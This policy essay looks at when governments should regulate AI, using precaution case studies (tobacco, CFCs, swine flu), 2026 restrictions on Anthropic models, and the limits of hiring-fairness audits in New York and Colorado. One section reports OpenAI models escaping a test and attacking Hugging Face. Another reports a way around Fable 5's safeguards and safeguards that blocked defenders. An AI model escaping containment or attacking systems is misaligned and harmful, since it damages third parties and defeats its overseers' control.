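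Some AI risks can be studied before release, but others are hard to assess without real use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, puts misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers in the second group. These harms depend on how millions of people respond to AI, which a laboratory can't easily reproduce. But researchers can test whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment without releasing it to the public. Laboratory tests may miss some dangers, but releasing a model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons would be far too dangerous. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, so applying his argument to catastrophes would misuse it.

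Even when people can learn about a technology only by using it, limited use may be enough. If a trial in twenty schools would reveal most of what a national rollout would, a government can get the information while keeping the decision open. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about development in general: the policy depends on how quickly further development stops producing new information. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help people learn and could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also recommends small-scale experiments, while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in development. The two sides therefore disagree much less about small experiments than their models suggest.

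Small trials may miss harms that appear only when most people use the same system, such as many banks' AI tools selling the same shares at once. Some harms also take years to appear, however many people use the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore combines learning through use with learning over time. In its model, society can't scale the technology back, and the company may know more about the danger than the regulator and may care less about harm to others.

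In one model, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap stops an overconfident company from expanding faster than the regulator's own evidence justifies. A company with private evidence of danger can still go more slowly, which can only help society in this model. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so it doesn't have to bind itself in advance.

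This policy falls between a complete pause and unrestricted use, and it can apply to development as well as adoption. But the result assumes that one regulator can enforce the cap, so it doesn't address the concern about a careless rival abroad. The regulator also needs to measure how far a company has expanded. Computing power has the same weakness here as in trigger rules, and a limit on the number of users wouldn't restrict a model that a company uses only internally.

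## What past cases show about acting early and acting late

Waiting for more information makes sense only if the government acts once it has it. Past cases offer some evidence on whether governments do, and on whether false alarms or missed harms have been more common and more damaging.

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume appeared in 2001 and covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. A second volume followed in 2013. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. For asbestos, the warning came in 1898, and the EU's general ban took effect in 2005.

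The agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who will pay them. The harm from failing to act comes later, to people nobody can yet identify. For example, a factory owner knows what it will cost to replace asbestos this year, but not which workers will fall ill in thirty years.

All 14 cases were missed harms, so they can't show how often warnings come true. The editors started with hazards that nearly everyone now accepts and looked back for the first warning of each. Other warnings from 1898 came to nothing, and most people have forgotten them. The European Environment Agency also favours precaution, and its *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to precaution on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

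### How many alarms were false

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure and later research showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

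| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all in the United States. In 1976 the government vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It also required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to allow food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before.

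The 88 cases are complaints about precautionary rules by critics of regulation, most of them from a few books. The critics could prove their point in only four, which is surprisingly low, but this doesn't mean that only 5% of precautionary rules are mistakes. To find out how often regulators are wrong, someone would have to start from a list of rules instead of a list of complaints.

The 32 unsettled cases could also change the result. If regulators had acted in all of them and later research found no harm in any, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Evidence in some of these cases already points toward no harm. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

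The definition of a false alarm leaves out precautions that companies take on their own. Hansen and Tickner put Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, among the alarms that nobody regulated. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. The case doesn't count as a false alarm, even though American women had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again.

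A real risk can also lead to an excessive rule. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US research programme found no known damage to most forests. They acknowledge that judging whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective, and they published their criteria so others could repeat the exercise.

Their broader conclusion, that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, goes beyond this evidence. If a rule prevents a harm, nobody sees the harm, so the rule may look unnecessary. The benefits that a rule blocks are just as hard to see. US regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, and government estimates later put its benefits at more than twice its costs. But someone who caught salmonella in 1975 couldn't know whether irradiated chicken would have prevented it.

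Two of Hansen and Tickner's four cases contradict their suggestion that regulators can correct false alarms quickly. The saccharin label lasted from 1977 until 2000, and the pause on irradiation lasted nearly as long. Both cases support the claim that early rules are hard to undo.

### Tobacco, ozone and swine flu

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that smokers were much more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease, and Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the next year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies drowned out independent research when policymakers were making important decisions. Weaker federal rules also overrode stronger state ones.

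More research alone would not have ended that delay, because the companies were disputing evidence that was already strong. The California report says it does not attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI companies. The two industries are similar in that companies hold much of the evidence about their own products.

Governments acted on much less evidence to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet observed this loss when the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers were still arguing about its cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

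Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible came within months. In 1990 governments agreed to phase the gases out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. The treaty required regular scientific reviews and let its members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. It is probably the best example of a provisional rule working as intended, but it had advantages that a treaty on AI might lack, since few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. Even so, the treaty came 13 years after the warning, and some critics still called ozone loss a false alarm in 1994.

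The swine flu case is the best documented of the four false alarms. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said.

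About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. By then officials knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The expected epidemic never came. Vaccinations, lawsuits and compensation cost roughly $225 million.

Ford's decision was still reasonable given what he knew in March. A flu pandemic in 1957 had cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half the cost of a similar pandemic, a $135 million programme would be worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 4%.

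The government's mistake was to dismiss a cheaper option. One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. This was a serious objection, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the worst outbreaks. In later tests, the virus caused only mild illness in volunteers and monkeys, but the programme went ahead. If officials had stockpiled the vaccine and set conditions for releasing it, they could have used that evidence.

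These cases pair one of the worst missed harms, tobacco, with a fairly small false alarm, so comparing them makes missed harms look far worse than false alarms. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, though earlier rules would have saved only some of them.

Nuclear power might be a much larger example of too much caution. Critics argue that excessive fear stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders were already falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, mainly because reactors had become too expensive, and that nuclear waste was also a concern. They are right that fear was not the only cause, but they don't estimate how many people died from the pollution of coal plants that reactors could have replaced, so their answer doesn't settle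 which mistake did more harm.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

In 2026 the US government and an AI company each restricted an advanced model because of what it might do, so we can compare the evidence behind their decisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives access only to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public, alongside Mythos 5 |
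| 11 June | The research group Epoch AI publishes its assessment of Mythos |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws its order |
| 1 July | Access returns |

The April restriction was Anthropic's own decision and rested largely on its own tests. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier ones and reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

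Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of them measured how well a model could exploit a flaw. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

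Epoch AI's results support Anthropic's caution reasonably well. Anthropic also kept the restriction temporary and used it to let defenders repair their software, so it would have been useful even if the company had somewhat overestimated the danger.

The evidence for the Commerce Department's order is much harder to assess, because the government has not published it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor flaws that were already known.

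Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, so the marginal risk was negligible. It added that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that requiring perfect safeguards from everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have had evidence that they did not share. Epoch AI's assessment from the previous day couldn't settle the dispute because it measured what the models could do, while the government was apparently worried about whether people could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

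The order was also very broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the order was probably based on a power the department usually uses to restrict chip sales to China, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. Publishing the reasons for the order could have answered that suspicion.

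The government gave little explanation for lifting the order either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

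The order belongs among the unsettled cases under Hansen and Tickner's definition. Regulators acted on a suspected risk, but nobody outside the government can say with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Lifting the order doesn't prove that it was a false alarm, because Anthropic may have fixed something in the meantime.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but its effects may last longer. In a letter that August (US Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order, but this is only suggestive because share prices move for many reasons.

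Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the next decision. In June the White House told the federal AI testing unit to stop publishing its evaluations (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). In August the White House announced that it had finished its framework for reviewing models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported that it did not disclose the contents.

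### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The evidence was much stronger in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The harm had already happened, and both companies had described it publicly. Yet the White House did less than in June. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that President Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

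Members of Congress responded within days. One bill would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan bill from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the administration for an independent investigation.

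Getting information out of OpenAI took longer. The company answered Representative Casar's questions on 31 August, but his office called the response "insufficient" because it did not include the logs he had requested (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), he sent 16 questions and called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills.

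This is partly because people who accept that the attack was serious still disagree about the remedy. At the hearing, Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage their systems cause, while senators were divided over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*). Klonick argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes (2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*).

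The attack proved that such an incident could happen, but provided much less evidence about how much any particular rule would reduce the risk. The power the Commerce Department used in June would have helped little, because it restricts foreigners' access to a model, and this attack began in an American company's own test. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

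The attack also showed a drawback of caution. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to help with its defence because the safeguards on American models got in the way. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a safeguard that blocks both protects some victims but leaves others without help.

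In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses it had exploited remained, and the California report concludes that policymakers dealt with individual incidents instead of making structural reforms. The lawsuits against OpenAI could fall short in the same way if they punish one company without changing how the others run their tests.

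### Whether governments react in time

The time between a warning and a response varied enormously.

| Case | Warning | Government action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Cancer studies, 1950 | US warning labels, 1965 | 15 years |
| CFCs | Chemists' calculations, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Swine flu | Fort Dix outbreak, January 1976 | Decision to vaccinate, March 1976 | 2 months |
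| Fable 5 | Reported way around safeguards, June 2026 | Commerce Department order, 12 June | At most 3 days after release |

Stronger evidence did not bring faster action in these cases. The evidence against smoking was the strongest, yet governments took longest to act on it. They moved fastest when they thought the danger was close and an official could act without waiting for a new regulatory law. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they count against the assumption that a government will respond promptly once the evidence is good enough.

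The long delays were also survivable, which a delay over AI might not be. Smoking and CFCs did damage gradually, so late action still prevented much of it. People who quit smoking in 1965 lowered their risk of cancer, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The Montreal Protocol began with a modest limit that governments tightened over five years, an approach that would work poorly against a harm that happened within days.

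California did not enact SB 1047, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are the two best-known decisions to hold back on AI rules, but no one can yet say whether they were mistakes, because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. A fairer test would be to record today's warnings about AI before anyone knows which are right, then follow all of them, including those that lead to no rule and those that people would otherwise forget.

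## Whether algorithmic fairness tools are settled practice

Acting in time does little good if nobody knows what to require, which was part of the difficulty after the Hugging Face attack. Many researchers think governments are better placed to deal with AI's everyday harms, such as software that rejects job applicants because of their race or sex. They argue that methods for doing so already exist and that the law could require them now.

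The claim that fairness tools are settled practice gained attention in spring 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause work on more powerful AI. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) replied that the government should urgently regulate harms that were already happening. It suggested starting from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, by the researchers behind a well-known paper on the risks of language models, called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

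The executive committee of FAccT, the main research conference on algorithmic fairness, went further in a statement that more than 250 other people signed. The committee wrote that "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future" and called on policymakers to "fully deploy them". The signatories included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, and David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper criticising calls to wait for evidence. So people who disagree about catastrophic risks can agree that tools for present harms are ready.

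### Documenting, measuring and fixing a harm

To call algorithmic fairness tools settled practice is to claim that researchers have documented the harm, can measure it, and can fix it. A harm can be well documented without anyone knowing how to fix it. For example, doctors first described Alzheimer's disease in 1906 and still can't cure it.

The evidence that the harm exists is strong. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender point to wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They want policy to rest on "solid scholarship" about such harms instead of speculation about human extinction. They make a good case for which harms to study, but they don't show that anyone has a working remedy.

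Brookings' *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* describes a recruiting tool that Amazon built from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon stopped using it. Brookings recommends that organisations complete a "bias impact statement" before using an algorithm, audit it regularly, and involve people from different backgrounds and professions.

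These are sensible habits, but they leave the hardest decision to the organisation, which has to choose the threshold for measuring and correcting bias. Brookings includes this question in its template for the impact statement but offers no general answer, and it acknowledges that there is "no simple metric" of fairness that an engineer can apply.

### The impact ratio

The simplest measure, the impact ratio, compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If an employer's software advances 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.38 divided by 0.50, or 0.76.

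Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

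The number of applicants strongly affects how likely it is that a ratio of 0.76 arose by chance. If 50 men and 50 women applied, the software advanced 25 men and 19 women, and advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8. If 5,000 of each applied, the software advanced 600 fewer women than men, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The impact ratio also doesn't account for whether the applicants were equally qualified. A tool could select people at unequal rates because it is biased, because the groups differ in some relevant way, or both. Other measures compare a tool's error rates across groups, but these can give conflicting results.

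### Why measures of fairness conflict

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate.

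Both findings can be true. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how four quantities constrain one another. For COMPAS, the base rate is the proportion of a group who reoffend. Precision is the proportion of people the software flags who do reoffend, and the miss rate is the proportion of reoffenders it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the proportion of people who don't reoffend whom it flags anyway. They are related as follows:

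false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the software flags | 400 | 160 |
| Other people the software flags | 100 | 40 |
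| Precision | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The software is equally precise for both groups and misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the other group.

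A developer could reduce the false positive rate in group A to 5%, but the software would have to miss 80% of the group's reoffenders to keep its precision at 80%. The developer could instead raise the rate in group B to 20% while keeping its miss rate the same, but half the people flagged in that group would not reoffend. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the software makes no false alarms in either group, or it catches no reoffenders.

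The base rates may be wrong. Courts usually learn about reoffending through arrests, and Brookings points out that differences in policing can affect arrest records. If police arrest people in group A more often for the same behaviour, part of the gap between 50% and 20% comes from policing. Even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce that gap.

Legislators can still choose a measure. They might decide that jailing someone who would not have reoffended is the worst mistake and require similar false positive rates, accepting that other measures will differ. But a law that only required "fair" software would leave this choice to the developer. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that more concrete proposals for AI rules expose more conflicts between values. Chouldechova was on the FAccT committee that said the tools already exist, so she evidently doesn't regard her result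 as a reason to wait.

### What happens when developers correct a system

Hiding race and sex from the software often fails to remove bias. Brookings explains that other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. Hiding sex can even create a bias. Women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a tool that ignores sex may overstate women's risk of reoffending.

Developers can try to make software fairer by changing the training data, changing what the software learns to predict, or using a different cut-off score for each group. Separate cut-offs are the easiest to apply, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from setting them by race or sex in employment tests.

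Some corrections have worked in commercial products. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software that identifies a person's sex from a photograph. The software was nearly always right about lighter-skinned men and often wrong about darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions.

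| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

These improvements are large, and they did not require lower accuracy for other groups. But Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs as the first study, so the results may overstate how well the new versions worked on other pictures. They also tested software from two companies that the first study had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. Publicity had apparently led the named companies to fix a problem that others still had, which is a reason to require every company by law to apply a known remedy.

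Other corrections don't carry over to new settings. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied software that detects disease in medical images, including chest X-rays, and corrected it to perform similarly for different groups of patients. The corrections worked on images from the same source as the training data, but the software often became less fair again on images from elsewhere. A hospital that bought such a tool would have to check how it worked for its own patients rather than rely on the developer's results.

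Organisations also don't always measure whether their corrections worked. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. According to Brookings, the county commissioned outside research that found higher error rates for some racial and ethnic groups, then introduced a rebuilt version in November 2018. Brookings presents this as a success for independent auditing but gives no figures on whether the new version reduced the disparities.

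### New York City's audit law

New York City is the best test of what happens when a law requires fairness tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check them every year. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary online and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can still comply.

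Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that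 answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers do publish may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in a related study, people who work in auditing said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue for discrimination, and the damages could exceed the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

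Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough for the audit to be counted.

Missing data makes the published ratios much less informative. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if none of them advanced (40 of 150 women), to 1.2, if all of them did (90 of 150).

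Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assumes that all applicants with missing data belong to the same group. But if they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, although those employers may use different cut-off scores. It also allows test data when there are too few real applicants. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that audit did not measure the tool.

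The city's measure for tools that score applicants also poorly matches how employers use them. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the audit would not reveal.

### What the city missed

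In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

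The complaint system worked no better. When state auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints therefore doesn't show that few employers broke the law.

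The city answered that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate those the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, so the company would benefit from stricter enforcement.

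The gap between one problem and 17 reflects worse on the city than on the method. The state's auditors worked from the same published documents and could recognise potential violations in the data, the posting and the independence of the employers' auditors. But they only checked whether employers had followed the audit rules. Even if every employer had followed them, the city still wouldn't know whether the tools discriminated or whether the law had reduced discrimination.

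New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Evidence about these effects would be more useful than another count of how many companies posted an audit.

### Why Colorado repealed its duty

Colorado went further than New York City but then withdrew. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company using such a system would have been presumed to take reasonable care if it followed the act's procedures, which included running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and reviewing it every year.

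The act set no numerical limit on disparities, so companies would have had to decide which measure to use and how large a gap was acceptable. The presumption gave them some certainty, but it rewarded following a procedure, whether or not the procedure made decisions fairer.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, National Law Review reported. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court in April 2026, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026) while the case continued.

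On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before that duty took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that existing anti-discrimination law still covers decisions made with these tools. However, companies will not have a separate duty to look for discrimination in advance.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires companies, starting in January 2027, to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but the company has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A rejected applicant can't tell from an explanation of their own result whether the tool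 scores a whole group poorly.

EPIC, a privacy group, criticised the loss of the impact assessments and other safety requirements. But a representative of the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, testified for the new law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing record (2026). Support for the law therefore wasn't limited to companies that wanted less regulation.

Colorado's repeal provides almost no evidence about whether fairness tools work, because no company ever had to use them under the act. It does show that people disagree about the goal as well as the method. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects without proof of intent. The impact ratio measures those effects, so people can disagree politically about its purpose even though the math is simple.

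The failures in New York and Colorado have different causes, and better algorithms would fix few of them.

| Failure | Main cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Different measures of fairness conflict | Method | Legislators choose which mistakes matter most |
| Auditors don't know applicants' race or sex | Method | Better data, or published ranges instead of single ratios |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Wording of the law | A broader definition that outsiders can check |
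| Audits use other employers' data or random numbers | Wording of the law | A duty to use the employer's own records where possible |
| Officials miss problems and lose complaints | Enforcement | Training, staff and active inspections |
| Colorado removes the duty before it applies | Politics | Agreement on whether unequal effects should count |

People who consider algorithmic fairness tools settled practice could reasonably say that New York used them badly. The wording and enforcement of Local Law 144 caused much of the trouble, and Gerchick and colleagues propose practical repairs, such as a public archive of audits in a standard format. But besides a formula, a law needs employers who collect the data, auditors who use it properly, and officials who notice when either fails.

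### Critics who want regulation but distrust audits

Some of the strongest criticism of fairness tools comes from people who want more regulation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, notes that businesses sell AI audits although there are no clear standards for them and no consensus on which harms to look for. It worries that companies will treat audits as a routine expense and avoid more fundamental changes. Technology companies have also developed auditing tools, which gives them influence over how others will judge their products.

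Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, gave the US Senate a similar warning. He wanted Congress to act, but said that industry had used procedural checks to turn data protection law into a "managerial box-checking exercise" (Hartzog, 2023). The Center for American Progress (2023) was less hostile to audits, expecting them to play a key role in early AI rules, but considered them insufficient alone.

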